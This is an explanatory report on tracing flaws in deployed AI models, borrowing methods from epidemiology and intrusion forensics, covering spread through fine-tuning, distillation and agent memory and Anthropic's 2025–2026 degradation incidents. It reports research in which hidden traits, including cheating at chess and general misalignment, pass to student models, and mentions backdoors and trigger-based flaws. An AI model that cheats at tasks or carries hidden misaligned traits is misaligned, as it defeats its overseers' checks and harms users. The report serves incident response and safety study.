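Signed records of which software answered a request are slightly further along, mainly because customers want privacy. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the provider runs the model on special hardware, which issues a signed certificate of exactly which code is running. The customer's software can check the certificate before sending a prompt, and any reseller in between handles only encrypted text. Public logs keep the certificates, so an auditor can later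 find out what ran on a given day.

This would solve much of the problem of hidden intermediaries, because a router that sent the request to a stranger's computer would fail the check. But the certificate would identify the model version only if it covered the weights and system prompt as well as the code.

According to Miller, providers that specialize in this hardware carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day. Larger companies are becoming interested, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Security failures are still possible with this technology. Phala, which offers only this kind of service, was among the companies that published incident reports after the Dragos experiment.

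## When a flaw passes from one system to another

A flaw can spread beyond the people who read a faulty answer when another system builds on the flawed model's weights or outputs. A developer may train the flawed model further, or train a different model on its answers. The answers may also stay in code, documents or an AI agent's memory, where other systems read them later.

### Estimating how far a flaw spreads

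An exposure graph shows every system a flaw could have reached. To estimate how many systems the flaw affected, an investigator can give each link a transmission probability, the chance that the receiving system is affected if the sending system is. The expected number of newly affected systems per affected system is the sum of the probabilities on its outgoing links, or np if it has n links with the same probability p. This is the counterpart of R, the reproduction number in epidemiology, and AI developers do not appear to use it.

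Suppose a flawed model has 20 derived models and 30% of them keep the flaw, so 6 are affected. If each of those 6 has 0.1 derived models on average, and the flaw persists at the same rate, the next generation contains 0.6 models, of which 0.18 are affected. Each affected derived model therefore leads to 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 more on average, so the expected total over all generations is 6 / (1 − 0.03), or about 6.2, and the chain usually ends after the first generation.

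The original model passes the flaw to six derived models, but that figure covers only the first round of spread. Whether the flaw keeps spreading depends on how often developers build on those derived models. If 30% of new models keep the flaw, developers would need to build more than 3.3 models on average from each affected model for it to pass the flaw to more than one.

Public data suggest that most chains are far from that point. The 16,977 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues traced had 419 declared children, of which 43 were also flagged, or about 0.0025 flagged children per flagged model. Both counts are incomplete, but the true figure would have to be about 400 times higher to reach one.

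The number of derived models that keep the flaw can differ widely from the average. If one conversion tool produced all 20 derived models in the example, they might all keep the flaw or all lose it, even though the expected number with the flaw would still be 6.

### Further training of the flawed model

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights and keeps whatever the new training doesn't change. For example, most models fine-tuned from the sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues traced kept its unsafe file format.

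Flaws in behavior are less predictable. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) gave models harmful habits by fine-tuning them on one kind of bad answer, such as bad medical advice. They then trained each model on good answers from one of twelve combinations of subject and task. Most combinations cut harmful answers to near zero, whatever task the bad answers had involved. A developer who fine-tunes a model on good answers might therefore remove such a flaw without knowing it was there.

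*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found effects that lasted longer. The researchers tried to improve models' behavior during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The effects survived the later stages and then further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code. The two studies may have had different results because the models acquired the tendency at different stages or because the later data taught them different things. The pretraining study also tracked good behavior, and bad behavior may be less persistent.

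The point at which a derived model branches off seems to matter too. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with the same base but different later training gave way under pressure on different questions. A model's own late checkpoint (a copy saved during training) predicted its pattern best, and the base predicted it worst. For this kind of flaw, p is probably higher for models fine-tuned from the finished version than for models that other developers built from the same base. A lineage record should therefore state which copy a developer started from.

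Compressed copies probably have the highest p, since compression is meant to preserve behavior. Even for these copies, the number exceeds one only if the average affected copy has more than one derived model. That could happen for a while if developers keep merging and re-releasing a popular family of models.

### Training on the flawed model's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that the student can inherit the teacher's systematic errors even with abundant data. A developer who knows about the errors can try to filter them out, but in 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that some traits pass to the student through data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning.

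*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instructed a teacher model to act as if it loved an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They deleted every answer that contained anything else and fine-tuned a student model on the rest, leaving out the instruction. The student then named cats more often when asked for its favorite animal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original filter removed 23 to 38% of the answers, and that each student trained on 10,000 of those that remained.

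The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but appeared for only some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. It also occurred with code and written reasoning instead of numbers. Students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned too.

Transfer depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A preference for owls, for example, did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. If both models start from the same weights, a small enough step toward imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's training objective. The proof does not cover models that start from different weights.

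Experiments in 2026 mostly confirmed the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base model as the teacher improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy, while a student from another model family stayed below 10%. But the two models need not start from identical copies. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between different checkpoints of one model, generally stronger when both checkpoints came from late in pretraining.

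Dubiński and colleagues also showed that models can pass on more than simple preferences this way. Students trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a chess task tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Other students partly learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. They did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for other prompts, so a general test could easily have missed the behavior.

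Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. It disappeared when they updated all of a student's weights instead of training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The experiments by Askin's, Dubiński's and Vo's groups all used adapters, so they don't show whether the effect survives when all the weights are updated. Adapters are a common way to fine-tune open models with less computing power, but these results may not apply to a company that retrains every weight.

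The shared-base rule has exceptions. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work in which biases passed between the Gemma and GPT families through ordinary text, even after filtering. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), selected examples of preferred and rejected answers changed four models unrelated to the one used to select them. In both cases, researchers built the datasets to carry a trait, so the results show that such transfer is possible but not how often it happens by accident.

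A teacher can pass on a flaw without writing the training text. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passed to students that wrote their own answers while the teacher only scored the words. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that traits sometimes passed through a judge model's scores, though not reliably. An exposure graph therefore needs a link from any model that scored training answers to the model being trained.

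Vo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the first had generated, and repeated the step until they had a chain of ten generations. Across three such chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% by the tenth. These percentages measure how strongly each model showed the trait, not p. All three chains still showed the trait at the end, but the researchers had chosen two of the three teachers because more of their output passed the filter.

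Without the usual system prompt, the last models never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a trace of the trait. A derived model can therefore pass a test and still carry the flaw, like an infected person without symptoms. It is unknown whether a model in that state would transmit the trait.

Repeated training rarely makes a trait stronger. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, trained models on documents written by their predecessors, and traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. This was much more common when each round of preference training continued from the previous round's weights instead of starting afresh.

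Something similar happened in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone identified the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. It is unclear how much of this increase came from reused outputs and how much from the reward itself.

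If a company replaces each model with a single successor, the expected number of models that inherit a flaw directly from each flawed model cannot exceed one within that product line, though the flaw can last for generations and grow stronger. Outside the company, many student models can be trained on one teacher model's outputs. A hidden trait will probably affect few students unless they share the teacher's base model, but a visible error can pass to students with any base. If ten developers train on a popular model's answers and each has a 20% chance of missing the error, the expected number is 2. It stays above one only if other developers reuse the students' outputs just as widely, which seems unlikely for most models.

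### Outputs that other systems read later

A flawed model's stored output can mislead any system that reads it, whatever model that system runs on. If a flawed model writes a function that rounds prices the wrong way, a coding agent that uses the function as a pattern may repeat the mistake in ten other files. It is hard to say how often this happens in code and documents, because the available experiments concern agent memory, the records an AI agent keeps from one task or conversation to the next.

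*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes the basic mechanism in a driving agent. The agent retrieves a faulty record as an example, makes a similar error in its current task, and stores the result as another record.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how long an error lasts in *When Errors Become Memories*. They built 144 conversations and compared what followed a correct answer from the assistant at one point with what followed an incorrect one. The error could continue through the assistant's memory, or through a user who based the next question on it. Its influence generally faded over later turns but lasted longer through memory, sometimes after the error had disappeared from ordinary answers. Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, repairing the questions removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%.

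Deleting a faulty memory may not be enough if the agent has already acted on it. Many agents condense their past tasks into general rules. An agent that follows a faulty rule leaves records of what it did, and it may later derive the same rule from those records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't establish that one caused the other.

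Their alternative is to keep the records but discard the rules after each task. Agents that did this succeeded more often than agents that stored only rules, in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Success rates don't measure how far errors spread, though, and a faulty record can still mislead an agent on a later task.

If an agent's memory is private, an error can multiply there while the number of affected systems stays at one. The error can spread further when agents share a memory or write to documents that others use. A training run happens once, but new systems can keep reading a faulty document, so the expected number of further faulty documents it leads to grows until someone corrects it. Suppose five new systems read the document each week, and 2% of them repeat the error in equally popular documents of their own. Each faulty document then leads to an average of 0.1 more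 per week, which adds up to more than one if nobody corrects it within ten weeks.

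## Telling affected users from those merely exposed

A complete exposure graph includes every affected user, so the number of exposed users is an upper limit on the number harmed. The true number may be much smaller. Nguyen and colleagues note, for example, that a model with an unsafe file format poses little practical risk if nobody loads it.

### Attack rate, dose and susceptibility

The attack rate is the share of exposed people who turn out to be affected. It depends partly on the dose, which here is the number of faulty answers a user received, and partly on susceptibility, the chance that one faulty answer affects a particular user. Susceptibility to a disease depends largely on immunity, but for a model flaw it depends on what the user asked for and what they did with the answer.

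Suppose a flawed version writes code that miscalculates dates. A user is affected only if they asked for date calculation code, ran it, and had no test that caught the error. If 10% of exposed accounts asked for such code, 40% of those ran it, and half of those had no test that caught the error, the attack rate is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2%. Among accounts that ran the code, it is 50%, so an attack rate is hard to interpret unless the provider states which group it covers.

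A dangerous answer about drug doses might have a far lower attack rate. If one exposed user in 1,000 asked the question and one in five of those acted on the answer, the rate would be 0.02%. Among a million exposed users, 200 would still have taken the wrong dose.

If each faulty answer has the same independent chance s of affecting a user, someone who received n of them is affected with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is 2%, one answer gives a 2% chance, 10 give 18% and 50 give 64%. The attack rate rises when routing concentrates faulty answers on fewer people, even if total harm does not rise. In the earlier routing example with 400 faulty answers, routing each request separately spreads them over about 331 users and affects about 8, an attack rate of 2.4%. Routing by account gives 8 users 50 each and affects about 5, an attack rate of 64%.

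In practice, the risks from separate answers are rarely independent. Someone who never runs the code is safe however many faulty answers they receive, but if a user copies the first faulty function into every project, that single answer may cause most of the damage they suffer.

### Over-tracing in intrusion analysis

Investigators of computer break-ins have long faced lists of exposed files and programs that are far too long. They work from system logs, which record events such as a program reading a file or starting another program. Each event is a dated, one-way link between two such items. King and Chen describe a tool called BackTracker in *Backtracking Intrusions*. It starts from a suspicious file or program and follows these links backward in time.

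In one real attack, a day's log contained 155,344 objects (mostly files and programs) and about 1.2 million events. Tracing backward left 5,281 objects, still too many to examine easily. Many of the links were incidental. For instance, each new command shell reads a history file that earlier shells wrote, so every session seems to depend on all the previous ones. King and Chen write that "affecting an object is not the same as controlling an object". Filtering out such files and other routine activity left 24 objects, but they warn that some kinds of filtering can also remove a vital link.

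Forward tracing has the same problem. Ordinary logs don't show which input led to which output, so investigators have to assume that everything a program writes depends on everything it has already read. This is known as dependence explosion. In *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar traced forward from ten staged attacks and flagged 111,082 objects in total. Their own method flagged 2,833 and missed nothing relevant. It assumes that a normal program becomes less suspect within a fraction of a second of reading suspicious data, because an exploit usually succeeds or fails at once. It also lowers the level of suspicion each time the data passes through another file.

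The first of these rules would not suit a model flaw, since saved errors don't fade with time. The second might suit one, because an error has to get past each person or program that handles it. A provider could also cause a dependence explosion by treating everything a company wrote after receiving its first faulty answer as exposed. To avoid this, the company would need to record which answers went into which documents.

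*ProGQL* (Shao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result. Tracing backward from 14 attacks produced an average of 171,000 links, although one attack accounts for most of that and the median is about 31,000. Weighting the links, ranking the possible entry points and tracing forward from the highest-ranked ones cut the average to 180 links, of which about 10 were real attack steps.

That result is partly due to hindsight. The researchers knew the real steps and generally kept adding entry points until they had found them all, which an investigator facing a new attack cannot do. When they filtered links by weight instead, they lost an average of 43% of the attack steps. Yet investigators still need to filter. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which technical managers wanted graphs of only about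 10 to 100 links.

### Packages that contain a flaw but cannot reach it

Software packages are a closer parallel to derived models and applications, because a program can inherit a flaw from any component it is built on. Simple counts of exposure are high. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues examined 1,077,946 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, in *Original Sin of npm* (2026), and found that 21.6% had a known vulnerability in their dependencies. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) covers about 4.1 million releases in the equivalent registry for Java. Only 1% of them had a vulnerability of their own, but another 46.8% had inherited one.

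Neither count shows whether a program can reach the vulnerable code. To find out, Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, mapped which functions call which others in about 3 million Java package versions. About 1.1 million versions depended on a vulnerable package, but only 1.2% of those had a chain of calls leading to the vulnerable code. The share varied widely between flaws:

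| Package containing the flaw | Versions that depend on it | Versions that can reach the flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| jackson-databind | 233,430 | 1,153 | 0.5% |
| netty-codec-http | 142,177 | 90 | 0.06% |
| dom4j | 47,820 | 1,438 | 3.0% |

The dom4j flaw had about a third as many exposed dependents as the netty-codec-http flaw, but 16 times as many dependents that could reach it. A provider that ranked its incidents by the number of exposed users could similarly deal with a less harmful incident first.

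Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, checked 113 scanner alerts by hand and confirmed 9, so 92% were false alarms. Checking which functions each program called reduced the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all 9 real ones. The sample was small, and the paper gives its size inconsistently, listing 16 projects in the results but mentioning four in the text. In a separate automated test of 12 Go projects, 31 of 121 alerts (26%) involved reachable code.

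These shares are hard to compare because Mir and colleagues counted package versions, while Zhou and colleagues counted alerts. Both groups found that most exposed software cannot reach the flaw, but none of these shares predicts the attack rate of a flawed model.

Even reachable code may be harmless. Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *SCARVA*, give the example of MongoDB, a database program that included a vulnerable compression library and could call it, but by default never used it for network messages. They also asked AI agents to judge whether a vulnerability affected a program in 54 cases. Working alone, the agents scored between 56% and 67% on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for affected and unaffected programs, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 82%, after a panel of four other agents reviewed the evidence. The agents struggled most with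 programs that had no known vulnerability, often hedging or reporting one that didn't exist. A provider that used AI agents to sort its exposed accounts might get similar false alarms.

### Status labels

Software suppliers can publish their conclusions in a format called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency, requires each statement to give one of four statuses for a particular vulnerability in one or more products:

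- **Not affected:** Users don't need to do anything about this vulnerability.
- **Affected:** The author of the statement recommends action and must describe it.
- **Fixed:** The listed product versions contain a fix.
- **Under investigation:** The author has not yet reached a conclusion.

"Affected" has a broader meaning here than in tracing a model flaw. A product can be "affected" before anyone has exploited the vulnerability, whereas an affected user of a flawed model has already suffered some harm. Fixing a model does not correct its stored outputs, so they would need a status separate from "fixed".

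A "not affected" statement has to include a reason. CISA lists five standard reasons, most of which have a counterpart for models. The counterparts in the right-hand column are adaptations and do not come from CISA.

| Standard reason | Possible counterpart for a flawed model |
|---|---|
| The component is not present | The customer never received output from the flawed version |
| The vulnerable code is not present | The customer's settings removed the flaw, such as a manual choice of higher reasoning effort |
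| The program never runs the vulnerable code | The customer never gave the model the kind of task that triggers the flaw |
| An attacker cannot control the vulnerable code | None for an accidental flaw, but relevant to a backdoor that needs a trigger |
| Built-in protections prevent exploitation | A reliable check caught every faulty answer before anyone used it |

VEX has no default status, so a product without a statement is not presumed safe. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a study of construction software, applies the same principle. It completed scans of 494 of 904 repositories and did not count the rest as unaffected in its main results. If a customer's logs have disappeared, a model provider should likewise keep investigating whether that customer was affected. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX only communicates a conclusion, and somebody still has to do the analysis.

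### Replaying prompts, searching outputs and asking users

A provider could use three kinds of test to sort exposed accounts. These are proposals rather than an established procedure for AI incidents.

The first method is to replay stored prompts on both the flawed and corrected versions. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the provider should run each prompt several times and compare how often the two versions make the error. If the flawed version gets a question wrong in 30% of runs and the corrected one in 5%, about five in six of the flawed version's wrong answers are due to the flaw. The rest would probably have happened anyway.

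A replay needs the entire conversation, including any files and search results the model saw, and a working copy of the flawed version with its serving software. A replay on correctly configured servers would miss a fault that occurred only on misconfigured ones. Even a perfect replay shows only what the model tends to answer, so if the provider still has the original answer, it should check that answer directly.

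The second test is to search stored outputs for a signature, a feature that the flaw produces and normal answers rarely contain. The stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers in 2025 were a good signature. A program could look for them in replies to English questions, although it would also flag users who had asked for a translation. A general decline in code quality has no such signature.

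Neither test can show whether users acted on the answer, so the third test is to ask them. A question such as "Did you run the script you received on March 2?", with a link to the conversation, relies less on memory than a general question about problems that month. People who suffered harm may be more likely to reply, which would make the attack rate among respondents too high. The provider should follow up a random sample of accounts and continue to treat anyone who doesn't answer as under investigation.

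Asking users takes up their time, while the provider can run the other two tests by itself. So it could search for signatures first, then replay the doubtful cases, and then ask only the users who probably received a faulty answer.

### Why most flagged accounts may be unaffected

A test's sensitivity is the share of affected accounts it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected accounts it does not flag. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 exposed accounts, of which 2% are affected, and a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

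| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Unaffected | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flagged accounts, or 27%, are affected. The test wrongly flags just 5% of unaffected accounts, but there are 49 times as many of those as affected ones. The test is still useful because it shortens the list by 93% and keeps nine in ten of the affected accounts. If the attack rate were 0.2%, the same test would flag 51,700 accounts, and only 3.5% of them would be affected.

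A second test can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same accuracy and independent errors, it would narrow the 67,000 accounts to 18,650, of which 87% are affected, but it would also raise the number of affected accounts missed from 2,000 to 3,800.

The provider can also use the number of flagged accounts to estimate the attack rate. If the rate is a, the test flags a share 0.9a + 0.05(1 − a) of all accounts. Setting this equal to 0.067 gives a = 0.02. The provider needs to know the test's accuracy to make this estimate, and could measure it by checking random samples of flagged and unflagged accounts.

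Intrusion detectors can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors in *How Far Should We Need to Go*. On one Windows machine, a detector caught 42 of 44 malicious items but also flagged 2,821 of 23,573 harmless ones, so only about 1.5% of its alerts were correct. When users' normal activity changed often, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items with no attack under way.

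### Ranking accounts and choosing a cutoff

Ranking accounts lets investigators start with the most serious cases. *NoDoze* (2019) describes a system that ranks security alerts by how unusual the events behind them are. In a test on 364 alerts at one company, the system consistently ranked real alerts above false ones, and a cutoff score would remove an estimated 84% of false alarms.

For a flawed model, a reasonable score is the expected harm, which is the chance that the account is affected multiplied by how bad the result would be. A higher dose raises that chance, but dose alone can mislead. Suppose one account received 40 faulty summaries, each with a 1% chance of causing an hour of extra work, for an expected loss of 0.4 hours. Another account received one faulty database script with a 10% chance of causing 100 hours of repairs, for an expected loss of 10 hours. The second account should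 come first despite its much lower dose.

Where to stop depends on how serious each of the two possible mistakes is. Missing an affected user leaves the harm unrepaired, while alarming an unaffected one wastes time and may worry them or lead them to abandon a correct answer. People who receive too many false alarms also start to ignore later warnings, as Zhou and colleagues note.

Let M be the harm from missing an affected user and F the harm from alarming an unaffected one. If p is the chance that an account is affected, contacting its owner is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M).

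In the example with a million accounts, p is 27% for flagged accounts and about 0.2% for the rest. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and the provider should contact only the 67,000 flagged accounts. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the provider should run the second test before contacting anyone. For a flaw that could kill someone, a missed case might be 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold would then be 0.1%, and the provider should contact all 1,000,000 accounts.

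## Working back from complaints to the faulty version

Users may complain of worse answers before the provider knows which version, server or setting is responsible, or whether anything has changed. Engineers then have to begin with backward tracing.

The closest parallel in public health is a common-source outbreak, such as food poisoning after a wedding. The guests fall ill from eating the same dish, and few catch the illness from one another, so investigators ask what they ate rather than whom they met. People who complain about a model have usually had no contact with each other, but each may have received answers from the same faulty version.

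### How investigators find a contaminated food

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, explains in *Multistate Foodborne Outbreaks* that investigators begin with a case definition, which sets out who counts as part of the outbreak. It usually specifies the germ, its DNA fingerprint, the symptoms and the dates of illness. Williams, Whitlock and Wise write in *Acute Enteric Disease Outbreaks* that investigators generally start with a broad definition and refine it as they learn more.

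For the problems with Claude in August 2025, a broad definition might have included every report of worse answers that month. A narrow one might have included only English questions that got stray Thai or Chinese characters in reply. Whether a fault is visible can depend on which definition is used. Suppose garbled text normally accounts for 5% of complaints, and a faulty server build triples the number of garbled-text complaints from its users. Their total complaints rise by only 10%, which is easy to miss, while their complaints about garbled text rise by 200%.

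Investigators next list what the cases share. Health officials interview patients about meals, shops, restaurants and travel, often weeks after the illness began. Patients forget, and many never knew which herbs or spices were in a dish. A provider with good logs can look up the equivalent details. Either way, investigators can identify only the causes that their questionnaire or logs cover. When a new suspicion arises, health officials go back and ask the earlier patients about it. Similarly, if a user mentions that Claude Code became forgetful after the user's lunch break, engineers could check how long the session had been idle in every earlier complaint.

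Investigators then compare the attack rate, or the share of people who fell ill, between those who ate a food and those who did not. Food Safety Magazine describes this as a basic epidemiologic procedure. If 30 of the 60 wedding guests who ate the salad fell ill, but only 2 of the 40 who avoided it, the rates are 50% and 5%, and the salad is the obvious suspect. No guest list exists for a national outbreak, so CDC often compares patients' answers with a survey of what healthy people eat. The most recent survey, from 2018 and 2019, covered 38,743 people.

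Finally, officials trace the suspected food back through shops, distributors and producers. If patients ate different brands of salad that one facility had packed, the contamination probably happened there or earlier. One of the 2025 bugs followed the same pattern. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably Claude Opus 3, and Anthropic traced it to a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a particular chip. If engineers had looked only at the models, they would have seen two unrelated faults.

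Williams and colleagues distinguish epidemiologic evidence, evidence from tracing the supply route, and laboratory results. Investigators usually want clear evidence of two of these kinds before they name a source. For a model, the counterparts would be complaint rates, deployment records and a reproduction of the fault. A negative laboratory test does not clear a food, because the germ may be in only part of it. Failing to reproduce a fault is similarly weak evidence that a model version is sound. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

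### Locating a source from the pattern of cases

Tracing a supply route can be slow. In 2011, an *E. coli* outbreak in Germany sickened 3,842 people and killed 53. Authorities took 38 days from the start of the outbreak to warn the public about the source, sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony.

Manitz, Kneib and colleagues (2014), in *Origin Detection During Food-borne Disease Outbreaks*, tested a method that needs only the locations of cases and a model of how food moves between Germany's 412 districts. If P is the share of the food leaving one district that goes to another, the link from the first to the second has a length of 1 − log P, so links that carry a larger share are shorter. The length of a route is the sum of the lengths of its links, and the "effective distance" from one district to another is the length of the shortest route.

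For example, if 1% of a district's food goes directly to another district, that link has a length of about 5.6. If half goes to a wholesaler elsewhere, which sends half of its food to the same destination, the two links add up to about 3.4. The indirect route is shorter because contaminated food is more likely to take it.

The cases in an outbreak look scattered on an ordinary map because some food travels far, but they spread outward in a regular wave when measured by effective distance from the true source. The method therefore tries each district as the source and picks the one that gives the most regular pattern. It correctly located the source of the 2011 outbreak, although the researchers already knew the answer. They also had no shipment records, so they estimated food flows from population and distance.

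Related methods aim to identify a product or company instead of a place. *A Gravity-Based Food Flow Model to Identify the Source of Foodborne Disease* estimates which retail brand sold contaminated food. In simulated outbreaks in one German county, its estimates stabilized after about 10 to 30 reported illnesses. *A Likelihood-Based Approach to Identifying Contaminated Food Products Using Sales Data* uses sales data to speed up investigations that usually take weeks to months. *FoodChain-Lab* (Weiser, Thöns and colleagues, 2016) describes software that scores each company and product in a supply chain as a possible source. Investigators used the software in the 2011 outbreak and in a European outbreak of hepatitis A in 2013 and 2014.

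Geography matters little for a hosted model, and a provider with good logs can look up which server sent what to whom instead of estimating it. Scoring the supply chain is more relevant when complaints come from the customers of several companies. Investigators could list the models, routers and hosting companies behind each product and look for a supplier that the products share. However, the most popular supplier will be behind most of the products whether or not it is at fault.

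### Why the version with the most complaints may be sound

Suppose version A has 90,000 users and 450 complaints, and version B has 10,000 users and 150 complaints. The complaint rate is 0.5% for A and 1.5% for B. At A's rate, B would have about 50 complaints, and chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than 15, so the other 100 need another explanation. An engineer who compared only the number of complaints would investigate A first, because it accounts for 75% of them.

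Disease tracers can rely more on counts because, under the k(k − 1)·p_k bias that Kojaku and colleagues describe, being named by many patients is itself a warning sign. Having more users increases the harm a flaw in a model version would do, but it does not make a flaw more likely.

Unlike most food investigators, the provider knows how many people used each version, so it can calculate the rates directly. A company that sees only the complaints could instead ask a sample of satisfied users which version they had. In this example, 25% of the people who complained used B, compared with about 10% of everyone else, which also suggests that B is the faulty version.

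Even so, a higher complaint rate doesn't prove that B is flawed, because some groups complain more than others. The same totals could arise as follows:

| | Users of A | Complaints about A | Users of B | Complaints about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 7,000 | 140 (2%) |
| Everyone else | 81,000 | 270 (0.33%) | 3,000 | 10 (0.33%) |
| Total | 90,000 | 450 (0.5%) | 10,000 | 150 (1.5%) |

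Within each group, the two versions have identical complaint rates. B looks worse only because 70% of its users are developers, compared with 10% of A's. The provider should therefore compare similar users, but it can match them only on characteristics it knows about.

### What hid the causes in Anthropic's incidents

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month because the first reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. By then, several faults overlapped. Someone who used Claude Sonnet 4 in the last days of August could have been affected by the routing error, the bug that inserted stray characters, or possibly the compiler bug.

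The symptoms and their frequency also varied by platform, so customers on different platforms gave contradictory accounts of the same model. Together, the reports looked to Anthropic's engineers like random, inconsistent degradation.

Separating the complaints by symptom and platform would probably have exposed the stray characters sooner. It might have helped less with the routing error, which made answers worse without producing an obvious symptom. Comparing types of server would have been more useful for that error, since the misrouted requests all went to servers set up for very long inputs.

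The timing of complaints was also a poor guide to their cause. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two and had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. A list of deployments next to a daily graph of complaints would have helped, but a busy provider makes so many changes that several may coincide with any given jump.

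One cause was the removal of an earlier fix. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a fault in how Claude selected words. It removed the workaround in August 2025, believing that new code had fixed the underlying problem, but this exposed a deeper compiler bug. A list of possible causes should therefore include recently removed fixes.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result can miss an earlier error that annoyed the user. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

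The problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 were similar. Anthropic reports that the three changes together looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the faults at first. Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug harder to find. One involved message queues on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, and this change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers could therefore test the public version without seeing the bug, and they needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

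The caching bug also shows the danger of defining a case too narrowly. It made Claude forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes it also caused separate complaints about reaching usage limits too quickly. An investigator who collected only reports of forgetfulness would have missed many users affected by the same bug.

The instruction to write less posed a different problem. Anthropic introduced it together with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so complaints from Opus 4.7 users alone could not have shown whether the model or the instruction was responsible. CDC describes the same problem with salsa. If everyone who ate the tomatoes also ate the onions and peppers, investigators cannot identify the contaminated ingredient by comparing attack rates. Users of the older Opus 4.6 received the instruction without a new model, so a rise in their complaints would have pointed to the instruction.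 Anthropic instead found the cause by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time. In one evaluation, the instruction to write less lowered both models' scores by 3%.

### How staged release and random assignment help

In a staged release, a provider gives a new version to a small group of users before everyone else. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small "canary" groups in 2025. After the 2026 incidents, it promised that any change that might make the model less capable would be rolled out gradually, with a "soak period" in which the change runs for a while before wider release.

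Anthropic presents these measures as ways to catch problems earlier, but they could also make a fault easier to trace. Suppose a change reaches 5% of accounts on Monday, another 20% on Wednesday and the rest on Friday. If the change is at fault, complaints should rise in each group after that group receives it. A critical news story would probably raise complaints in all three groups on the same day. Investigators would also have a separate exposure window for each group.

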